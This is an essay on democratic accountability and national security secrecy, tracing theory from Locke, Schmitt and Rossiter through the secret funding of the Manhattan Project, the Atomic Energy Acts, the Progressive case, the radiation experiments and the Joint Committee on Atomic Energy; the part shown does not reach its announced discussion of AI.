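# Democratic accountability and national security powers, from the atomic bomb to advanced AI

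## Accountability and the security exception

Democratic accountability is the duty of those who hold power to inform the public and its representatives, justify their actions, and accept correction or removal. Elected governments meet this duty less fully when they decide about war, weapons and intelligence. The security exception is the set of laws and practices that exempts such decisions from the checks that apply to the rest of government. Political writers debated it long before atomic bombs or intelligence agencies existed, usually by asking what a ruler may do in an emergency. In the United States it grew into a permanent system after the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. By 2026, officials and companies were disputing how far it extends to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

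### The steps of accountability

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Giving an account usually takes three steps, which can be called information, justification and sanction. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and the results. The forum then questions the actor, and the actor has to justify its actions. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to resignation or a criminal penalty.

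Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thought that an account differs from a voluntary briefing because consequences are possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Publishing documents does not make anyone accountable in this sense, because it does not oblige any particular forum to examine them. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* gives a shorter test, which requires that those who hold power to account have information and the ability to impose sanctions.

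Accountability differs from approval, which comes before an act. Bovens treated accountability as retrospective and classed consultation and participation as inputs to a decision. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places it mainly after the event, but allows that monitoring can take place during an act and that officials may anticipate being held to account. A legislature approves a project when it votes the money, and reviews it when it asks a year later what the money bought. Oversight, meaning review of executive action by a legislature, court, inspector or other body outside the chain of command, mostly happens afterwards. Review can lead to an official's punishment or improve the next decision, but only a requirement for prior approval can stop the act, which matters a great deal when nobody can undo it.

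### A secret purchase

Suppose a defence minister wants to buy a new missile for two billion dollars. Normally, the legislature approves the money in advance, auditors check the spending, and a committee questions the minister. Members who dislike the answers can cut the next budget or press the minister to resign, and voters judge all of them at the next election.

Now suppose the minister hides the money under another heading and tells no one. Members then have no information about the purchase, so they cannot demand a justification for it or impose a sanction on the minister. They did vote on the budget, but they approved the money for a different purpose.

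When a minister briefs a few senior members on a missile purchase and forbids them to discuss it, they have the information and can question the minister, but they cannot ask an independent engineer whether the missile works or a colleague whether the price is fair. The process breaks down at the sanction stage, because stopping the purchase takes a majority and most members do not know about it. Voters cannot judge the minister or the members who kept quiet, so the legislature's accountability to the public lapses as well.

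If the minister tells the whole legislature only after the missiles have arrived, members may still get full information and a proper justification, but they can no longer refuse the missiles. They may be able to sanction a minister who is still in office by forcing a resignation, but one who retired two years earlier has little to fear.

Three legal devices account for much of this. Classification marks information as secret, which limits it to cleared people who need it for their work. It keeps most members from knowing about the missile and stops the few who know from talking. An emergency power is available only when the executive declares or finds an emergency, and it can let the minister buy the missile without waiting for the usual vote. Judicial deference is a court's acceptance of the executive's judgement on a question the court could decide for itself. If a rival manufacturer sued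 over the contract, a deferential judge would accept the minister's claim that security required the secrecy, and the company would lose without the minister having to prove the claim.

### Arguments for and against an exception

Speed is the oldest argument for letting the executive act alone. The English philosopher John Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise* (1690) that a legislature is not always in session and is usually too large to act as quickly as carrying out the laws requires. He also argued that legislators cannot foresee every accident. For example, a law that protects houses does harm if it stops someone from pulling one down to keep a fire from spreading.

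A related argument is that a crisis requires unity of command. John Dean, a former counsel to the president, made it in *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency* (2002), nine months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He quoted Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the US Constitution, who thought the "energy" of a single chief executive was essential to protection against foreign attack. Dean went further and claimed that government by committees or legislatures never works in a crisis. That claim is too strong. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter compared emergency government in the United States, Britain, France and the German republic of 1919–1933, and cited the British Parliament of 1942 as evidence that a legislature can be indispensable in a war.

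Another reason for secrecy is to keep information from enemies. A foreign government that learns how the missile works can copy it or prepare a defence, and five people keep a secret better than five hundred. This is a good argument for withholding the design from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding the price from a committee whose members have clearance. The argument also weakens as the missile ages.

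The first argument against a security exception is that officials who do not have to explain their decisions hear fewer objections, so bad decisions last longer. Rossiter, who defended emergency government, conceded that executives in a crisis usually ask for more power than they need and issue decrees that a legislature answerable to the public would never pass. He also conceded that British and American authorities had occasionally imposed martial law in the name of an internal crisis when their real purpose was to keep a privileged group in power. Officials who decide what is secret may also be tempted to use that power to hide mistakes.

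Rossiter worried about the lasting effects of emergency powers as much as their abuse. He wrote that every constitutional government that had used such powers had changed permanently in some way, always towards a stronger state. He did not think every such change was bad, and allowed that Congress may have been wise to conclude from the crisis of 1933 that the federal government should have wider powers over agriculture. But he objected that people make lasting changes under the pressure of a crisis, without deliberation, and then find them far harder to reverse than to make.

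The need for speed and unity of command can excuse acting without a vote, but neither is a reason to refuse an explanation a year later. Of the three arguments, only secrecy from enemies can justify silence after the danger has passed, so a government that wants a lasting exception has to rely mainly on that one.

### Who judges that an emergency exists

Locke called the executive's power to act at its own discretion for the public good "prerogative". It applied where the law was silent and sometimes allowed the executive to act against the law. He had in mind a monarchy in which the king summoned parliament. In his view, the power depended on the people's permission. They let good princes extend it because they could see that the results served them, and they were free to limit it by express law when later princes abused it. Locke insisted that such limits took away nothing that had ever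 belonged to the prince.

Locke asked who should judge whether a ruler has used prerogative rightly. He answered that between such an executive and a legislature that depends on him for its meetings there can be "no judge on earth". The people can only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means resistance, and he expected them to do so only when a majority felt the wrong and had grown weary of it. He also quoted a saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors used them as precedent and claimed the same powers as a right. Resistance can check a ruler only if the public can see what he did, so it could apply to a house pulled down in a fire but not to a secret purchase.

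In *Political Theology* (1922), the German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception", meaning the person who decides both whether an extreme emergency exists and what to do about it. He argued that laws are general rules and work only in a normal situation. Nobody can list in advance the details of an extreme emergency or the measures it will require, so a constitution can at most name who may act. In his account, if nobody can check that person, then that person is sovereign and may suspend the constitution itself. Schmitt applied this to Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919, under which the president declared the exception and parliament could at any time demand its end. In his view, the article controlled only the conditions for invoking the power and left the power itself unlimited.

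The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt* sets out several replies to Schmitt. A legal system can give an official the final word on a question without placing that official above the law. Legislators can also set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on the measures that follow. Schmitt answered that unforeseeable dangers will defeat any such limits. He has more difficulty explaining how many democracies plainly have a legal order even though nobody in them seems able to suspend the whole of it. Lars Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, objects that Schmitt's alternative to judicial review, a president who guards the constitution, offers individuals and minorities too little protection. Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, and scholars still dispute how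 far his earlier theory led him there.

A practical objection may matter more. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, observed that real emergencies seldom look like the suspension of law that theorists imagine. Governments change the normal rules but continue to govern through law. If she is right, the security exception is usually found in statutes, regulations and court rulings, and only rarely in a leader's decision to set the constitution aside. Schmitt's question still applies, because those statutes must give someone the power to decide that an emergency has begun.

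Rossiter wanted that somebody to be a different person from the one who gains the power. His model was the Roman Republic, which in a grave emergency gave one trusted man near-absolute authority by legal means, for six months at most, and expected him to step down as soon as he had finished the task. "Constitutional dictatorship" was Rossiter's deliberately exaggerated label for all such temporary powers in modern democracies, and he allowed them only to end the crisis and restore normal times. He set eleven conditions:

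- At the start, the powers must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order, someone other than the future holder must decide to grant them, the grant must provide for its own end, and every step must have a basis in the constitution or the laws.
- While the crisis lasts, the government must change no more than the crisis demands, adopt nothing permanent, and include people who represent every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the constitution.
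- At the close, officials must answer for what they did, someone other than the holder must decide when the powers end, the powers must not outlast the crisis, and the country must return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

Rossiter thought the United States had just passed the test. During the Second World War it had imposed military rule in Hawaii, suppressed seditious periodicals and forcibly removed tens of thousands of citizens from their homes on the Pacific Coast, and it was still a democracy. He mentioned the "individual injustices and hardships" in passing, though the people removed from their homes might have given them more attention.

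Rossiter was also lenient with presidents. Abraham Lincoln had in effect given himself emergency powers at the start of the Civil War, and Rossiter thought Lincoln had no alternative. Rossiter proposed that a president's declaration bringing emergency statutes into force should be provisional, that Congress should vote at once on confirming it, and that only Congress should be able to end the emergency. But he wanted to leave untouched the president's inherent power to act in extreme danger, even unconstitutionally. In the gravest cases this comes close to Schmitt's sovereign, except that Rossiter's president must still answer afterwards to courts, Congress and voters, as Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt answered to voters in the elections of 1864 and 1944.

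That safeguard works only if the crisis ends and the facts come out. Rossiter required every public act to have a public explanation eventually, but a weapons programme that stays secret for decades may never get one. He expected that emergency powers might become the rule in the atomic age.

### The United States as the main case

American presidents have had unusual freedom to decide that an emergency exists. Rossiter noted in 1948 that almost all of the president's emergency powers took effect on the president's own declaration, whereas under the French state of siege the legislature declared the emergency and the executive used the powers. The constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson made the same complaint about presidents in *"Constitutional Dictatorship" and the Iron Cage of the U.S. Constitution* (2020). In an earlier article that shares Rossiter's title, Levinson and Jack Balkin defined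 constitutional dictatorship as the right to make binding decisions and carry them out "unhindered by timely legal checks", and found elements of it in the modern presidency.

Congress is independent of the president and can run its own investigations. In a parliamentary system, a disciplined majority often supports the government, and Rossiter thought it hardly practical to expect such a legislature to decide independently about emergency powers. Because the United States has both a strong executive and a legislature with the means to resist it, it is easier to tell there when a check existed and nobody used it.

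The United States was the first country to build an atomic bomb. In *Constitutional Dictatorship in the Atomic Age* (1949), Rossiter asked who would make the decisions in an atomic war and what would remain of Americans' liberties. He said he found no clear answer in the vast literature on atomic energy.

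## 1939–1945: building the atomic bomb in secret

The United States spent about two billion dollars on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Officials told a few congressional leaders, who agreed to get the funding approved and keep the project secret. Any claim that the project was accountable to Congress depends largely on that agreement. The public learned of the bomb only in August 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

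### From six thousand dollars to two billion

The government first paid for atomic research in February 1940, spending $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. In October 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Roosevelt said he could find a way to finance the work, but told Bush not to start production without further permission. Bush therefore needed only the president's approval to start building a bomb.

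A small committee, later called the Top Policy Group, considered the wider questions. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) lists its members as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, the Harvard president James Conant and Bush himself. They invited the budget director, Harold Smith, when they discussed money. No member of Congress belonged to the group. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Bush told the group in December 1941 that pilot plants and related work would cost four or five million dollars, and that the Army should take over once full-scale construction began. In March 1942 Roosevelt answered Bush's letter and demanded "absolute secrecy". Officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

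The Army took on construction in mid-1942, and General Leslie Groves became head of the project that September. The project's leaders had chosen the Army partly because they thought it best able to enforce secrecy, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official account by the National Counterintelligence Center. The Army's budget was also large enough to conceal the cost of a factory. Wartime appropriation bills granted lump sums with few line items, so the project could draw on money that Congress had voted for "Engineer Service, Army" without a separate vote on the bomb.

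Nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work, so in December 1942 the project's leaders decided to build three large plants at once, two at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and one at Hanford, Washington. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the plan, which Bush had estimated would cost about $500 million. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum for Stimson, Groves (1945) put total spending at $1,493 million by the end of March 1945 and expected it to reach $1,950 million by the end of June. He added that the work was too new for anyone to have made even reasonable estimates in advance, an explanation that an appropriations committee would normally have questioned.

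### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the project had outgrown the Army's existing funds. It needed at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July, and its leaders decided they could not get that much without help inside Congress. Until then, Groves had applied his rule of compartmentalisation to legislators as well as to soldiers and scientists. People learned only what their own job required, and nobody could have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". Roosevelt now directed Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

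On 18 February 1944, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, in his office, along with the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson outlined the project's history, its cost so far and the total it would need. Bush explained the science and the likely destructive power of the weapon, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The National Counterintelligence Center records that the legislators pledged unreserved support and promised to find a way to handle the money in committee without disclosing its purpose. Bush found the meeting "most reassuring".

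In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: the majority leader, Alben Barkley; the minority leader, Wallace White; and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior member from each party on the military appropriations subcommittee. Marshall was away, so the War Department's budget officer, General George Richards, took his place. Stimson recalled that the senators promised "absolute silence" and pledged to prevent public discussion.

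Because these meetings were secret, the legislators could do little to check what they were told. In a 2024 Statecraft interview, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson said that one senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Rayburn had never heard of Bush, and Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission.

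Congress then approved about $800 million in 1944 under the heading "Expediting Production". Edmondson searched the records of floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it, although members had argued in committee about cadet training and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff. In a book she cited, the journalist Tim Weiner treats this budget line as the first instance of the American "black budget", the practice of hiding secret programmes under other headings.

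Accounts differ on how many legislators knew. Statecraft's introduction gives eight, Edmondson said "seven or eight", and a speaker quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* mentioned only "one or two key senators". In April 1945 Groves named seven, the three representatives and four senators who had attended the two briefings. His figure is the best supported, because he controlled who was told and wrote while the project was still secret.

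Other members of Congress heard parts of the story. The under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, wrote in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that he and Marshall had mentioned the project in general terms to the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in closed, off-the-record sessions. In February 1945 Patterson asked a second House subcommittee for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the project was secret and vital to winning the war, and that it had already cost $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and they did not object.

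### Truman, Engel and the visit to Oak Ridge

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated waste and corruption in the defence programme. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco. Groves had Stimson intervene, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. On 17 June Stimson telephoned Truman and asked him not to inquire about the plant, and Truman dropped the matter.

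His committee's interest nevertheless caused the War Department further trouble. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" project in Washington state. The Office of Censorship, which had asked editors that summer to print nothing about atomic energy, got the story withdrawn before it spread widely. Patterson also recalled that the committee had once decided to visit Pasco and that the department had refused.

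Wallace had helped to direct atomic policy as vice president, but Truman, who succeeded him in January 1945, did not receive a full briefing until 25 April, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death had made him president. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, notes that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes and that Groves's memorandum alone ran to 23 pages. He doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new information in that time. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like reading papers. Truman had previously investigated defence spending but, to Groves's relief, he showed no concern about the cost.

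Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He inspected military sites at his own expense, and the War Department had already talked him out of a trip to Oak Ridge. On 23 February 1945 he wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that he had heard the project involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product could keep Berlin burning for a year. He found such stories far-fetched. According to Wellerstein, Engel also threatened to oppose the project's funding and make the rumours public unless Stimson let him in on the secret.

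The next day, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his Republican colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project, although he supervised the "Expediting Production" money that helped pay for it. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out how the department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation if he learned no more. The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report within days. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some of the installations.

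Stimson and Groves expected more such demands, so they travelled to Oak Ridge on 10 April to prepare for a congressional visit. In May, with Truman's approval, Rayburn helped select five members of the House Appropriations Committee: Engel, Taber, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder and the chairman, Clarence Cannon. Groves and the officer who ran the district guided them around the plants for two days. They came back ready to support the next budget. Groves later wrote that they had asked whether the site needed more money, but Edmondson advised caution about some of his stories. She found no record of Engel's opinion. No group of senators toured a plant until after Japan's surrender.

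Together with the original seven, these five brought the number of members of Congress who had received a high-level briefing or a guided tour before Hiroshima to twelve out of 531. Engel got further than Truman because he was willing to publicly hold up the funding. In terms of Bovens's three steps, he got some information only by threatening a sanction first.

### What Soviet intelligence learned

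Soviet officials already had some secret information about the bomb project when Stimson telephoned Truman. By February 1943, American counterintelligence agents knew that the Soviet Union was obtaining information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, California. Employees there had passed it to members of the Communist Party, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. By April 1944, a Soviet agent had also collected technical information from the project's laboratory in Chicago.

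The most useful espionage took place at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, gave away information from the laboratory. The National Counterintelligence Center notes that the project's agents discovered none of this until after the war. Stalin learned of the project and the first bomb test through such sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Government Secrecy and Censorship*. While spies were collecting details of the design, Engel was still trying to find out whether the rumours about splitting the atom were true.

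The secrecy may still have been useful. The Soviet Union was an ally, and the main purpose was to keep the bomb from Germany and Japan. The project's leaders uncovered no Axis espionage against it during the war. They also had reason to worry about talkative legislators. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of the seven speaking to a reporter, guessed from the legislator's guilty face what he had said, and persuaded the reporter not to print it.

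But careless talk was common well beyond Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that project security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations and mostly found carelessness or ignorance. The spies who did the greatest damage worked inside the laboratories, so keeping Engel away from Oak Ridge did nothing to stop them.

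### Who advised on using the bomb

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. It had eight members, including Stimson, Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, a former senator who soon became secretary of state. None was a sitting legislator. The committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Its members feared that a warning would lead the Japanese to shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the bomb might fail. Stimson reported the advice to Truman on 6 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

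The British government had a stronger formal position than Congress. Under the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943, neither country could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Roosevelt did not always consult his own advisers either. Bush wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was "much disturbed" that the president had negotiated with Churchill over post-war atomic relations without hearing from the American policy group.

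Some people inside the project objected to using the bomb, and in the summer of 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition against it. His colleague Edward Teller told Szilard that he felt entitled to press for an end to secrecy about the broad issues, so that the public would have the facts, but not to object to how the military used the bomb. Neither man could take his case to Congress or the newspapers without revealing the secret.

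It is hard to find a moment when Truman decided to use the bomb. Groves said in an interview around 1963 that people wrongly imagined a formal paper in which the president ordered an attack on a given place after a given date. According to the history website Not Even Past, we can say with certainty only that Truman did not stop a process that already had enormous momentum. *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988) calls the record of presidential approval elusive even for the first test, in July 1945. Truman did take part in one decision about targets, when he backed Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto.

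Truman may also have misunderstood what he was allowing. He wrote in his journal on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this, though he acknowledges that most scholars disagree. If Wellerstein is right, secrecy had narrowed the discussion so far that even the president lacked an accurate account of the plan.

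Truman's control became clearer after the bombing of Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves reported in a memorandum that another bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on it that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

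He defended the two attacks by saying that they had saved a quarter of a million American lives. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) compares this with Marshall's June estimate of about 31,000. Few people outside the government could have challenged the larger figure at the time.

### The case for the leaders' consent

The best argument for the arrangement is that Congress had declared war on Japan and Germany in December 1941, and nobody expects a commander to seek a vote on each new weapon in a declared war. This argument supports the president's authority to use the bomb better than it supports the way he paid for it, because the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate money by law even in wartime. The project also had postwar aims. In September 1944 the American and British governments made an agreement with Belgium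 that gave them some control over uranium from the Congo for a further ten years, and Groves was already planning for continued American leadership in atomic energy.

Defenders can also point out that the leaders of both parties agreed. This was a real check, since any of the seven could have refused to help and made the appropriation much harder to pass. Most of their colleagues also knew they were voting for something secret and accepted their leaders' word that it was essential. But that did not amount to agreeing to build an atomic bomb, and the leaders had no authority to make that choice for them. Because the leaders had promised silence, they could not find out what their colleagues would have wanted. The first briefing also came nearly fourteen months after Roosevelt approved the $500 million plan, when stopping would have meant abandoning plants already under construction.

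As with the missile, the need for secrecy was a better reason to hide the bomb's design than to hide its cost. Patterson was willing to show Engel the cost of roads and houses once Engel threatened an investigation. Officials had already spoken to subcommittees in closed session, so they could have told all the appropriators more without telling the whole House. According to Wellerstein, project leaders also feared that Congress could stop the project by cutting its funds or forcing a public debate, which German intelligence probably could not do. Secrecy for that reason protects a policy from the legislature, so the need to keep information from an enemy cannot justify it.

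Secrecy may have slowed the work as well. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if compartmentalisation had not kept scientists from combining what they knew. Groves believed the rule helped by making people concentrate on their own jobs. The physicist James Franck accepted that the Army had to be unrelenting, but called the wasted talent and time a "stiff price".

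The reasons for the project also changed after the leaders had consented to it. In early 1944 officials feared that Germany was well advanced towards its own bomb. In April 1945 Groves wrote that there no longer appeared to be any possibility of Germany using one in the war. If the programme had been public, officials would have had to justify it again then, by the next budget debate at the latest. But the seven leaders had promised to prevent any such debate, and the five appropriators who visited Oak Ridge in May went to check whether the Army had spent the money well.

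After Hiroshima, Congress could discuss the bomb openly, but it was too late to refuse the money or prevent the attacks, and Roosevelt was dead. Congress could still decide who would control atomic weapons in peacetime, and it did so in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The practice of confiding in a few leaders continued after the war, and Congress later gave it a legal form in the Gang of Eight, the small group of leaders whom a president may tell about the most sensitive covert actions.

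## 1946 onward: permanent atomic secrecy and presidential control

When the war ended, Congress had to decide who would run the plants, laboratories and weapons that the Army had built in secret. It put atomic secrecy into permanent law, although by Rossiter's standards the wartime powers should have ended with the crisis. It also created a civilian agency to administer the law and a congressional committee to oversee the agency. Congress left the decision to use the weapons to the president, who still holds that power.

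### The Atomic Energy Acts

The War Department drafted the first major atomic energy bill, which its allies in Congress introduced in October 1945. The bill would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. According to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study, several senators feared that sending the bill to the Military Affairs Committee would suggest that atomic energy was only an instrument of war. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee instead, and became its chairman.

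McMahon's bill became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It gave the programme to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the act's stated purposes included keeping Congress "currently informed" so that it could legislate further. McMahon had at first wanted scientists to exchange information fairly freely, but Congress tightened the secrecy provisions after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The final act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission chose to release. Anyone who disclosed such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The category did not depend on a war or a declared emergency, and it had no expiry date.

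Wartime secrecy also affected the law's contents. The act stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain, although Roosevelt had promised Churchill continued cooperation. Hardly anyone in Congress knew of that promise, and McMahon later told Churchill that he would have written the act differently if he had known about it. Two senior senators were furious to learn in 1947 that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a say over American use of the bomb. In January 1948 the administration got Britain to give up that right.

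The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and allowed more sharing with allies. It kept the Restricted Data category and added weapon design to the definition by name. Under the current U.S. Code, officials can return declassified information to the category if they find that national security requires it.

### How information is "born secret"

Information is ordinarily classified when an official judges that releasing it would do harm, but Restricted Data is secret without any such decision. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) explained that the law defines a subject, and everything within that subject is secret, whoever produced it, unless the government releases it. A student who works out a bomb design from library books therefore holds secret information before any official has heard of it. The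 press lawyer James Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information, leaked it or taken it from an official source.

The government tested this doctrine against The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Early in 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government did not claim that he had seen classified documents. On 27 February the magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's secrets, and asked officials to check the technical details. They replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

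The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the law was too broad because it covered all information in the field, whatever its source. Government lawyers answered that a writer could create a secret by putting public facts together. Federal judge Robert Warren barred publication of the disputed passages on 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He believed this was the first order of its kind in American history. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but found that the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

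Warren rested much of his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren read the experts' statements himself and made his own findings rather than simply deferring. But if a judge compares the worst outcomes without asking how likely they are, almost any restriction looks reasonable when the alternative is annihilation. Warren also noted a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that similar cases could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering, and people have since proposed classifying some AI research.

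The injunction lasted less than six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government then stopped trying to keep the injunction, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, MTSU's encyclopedia entry on the case. Morland's article appeared that autumn. No appeals court ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

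Energy Department officials nevertheless told Congress that the law had worked, because courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the real weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. A department lawyer, Eric Fygi, conceded that this "may very well be true". The House Committee on Government Operations had trouble learning more, because witnesses declined to discuss a pending case and Warren's protective order covered key documents. The committee also asked why the government had sued at all, since the suit confirmed that Morland was right.

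### Radiation experiments

Officials also used atomic secrecy to hide conduct they expected the public to condemn. From 1944 the bomb project, and later the AEC and other agencies, paid for research that exposed people to radiation. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome named several patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium, and President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee led by the ethicist Ruth Faden to investigate.

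The committee reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored about 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that probably harmed nobody, and many contributed to medicine. Others were much harder to defend. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it, and none of the 18 could expect any medical benefit. Researchers fed radioactive iron or calcium to more than 70 boys at a Massachusetts institution, some of whom had joined what they thought was a science club. In Oregon and Washington, researchers irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners between 1963 and 1973.

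An AEC memorandum of April 1947 required secrecy for any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Neither reason concerned foreign enemies. Secrecy also weakened the rules meant to protect patients. In 1953 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, required written consent from subjects in some military experiments, but his memorandum was top secret, so many of the researchers it was meant to bind may never have seen it.

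Clinton apologised on the day he received the report, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium, nearly all of whom had died by then. Prosecutors and professional bodies could do little about decisions made half a century earlier. Only the first two of Bovens's three steps were still possible. The public got the information, and a later generation of officials tried to explain it.

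### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress had considerable power over the atomic programme as a whole during these years. The 1946 act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service notes that it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could handle legislation, and that scholars have called it perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. The committee had about 20 staff at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

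The committee was fairly passive until 1949, and then began to lead. In 1951 Congress amended the act to require the AEC to inform the committee of certain exchanges of Restricted Data with other countries at least thirty days before completing them. Later amendments required similar notice of several other decisions. These waiting periods gave members time to block a plan, and often the threat was enough. The 1954 act required the Defense Department to inform the committee too. From 1955 the committee wrote an annual bill authorising AEC programmes, and used it to start projects that the president opposed.

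The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's access could improve safety as well as increase spending. In late 1960 members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft. In one case, a single young American sentry was the only guard against an unauthorised take-off. The members questioned the officials responsible and pressed President John F. Kennedy to act, and in June 1962 he ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe that opened only with a code. The committee got the danger corrected without the public knowing about it.

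The Joint Committee therefore gave Congress a role despite atomic secrecy. It had expert staff, a legal right to information, and the power to refuse, all of which the seven leaders of 1944 had lacked. But it did little for members of Congress who did not sit on it. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. A 1974 White House file, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, recorded that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about atomic matters.

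Symington was also shocked by how close the committee was to the people it oversaw, especially Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. The legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service draws on, found that the members shared a sense of mission to develop atomic energy. They concluded that the country had probably spent far more on it than it would have under ordinary committees. Members who wanted the atomic programme to grow asked fewer hard questions about whether to go ahead than about delay.

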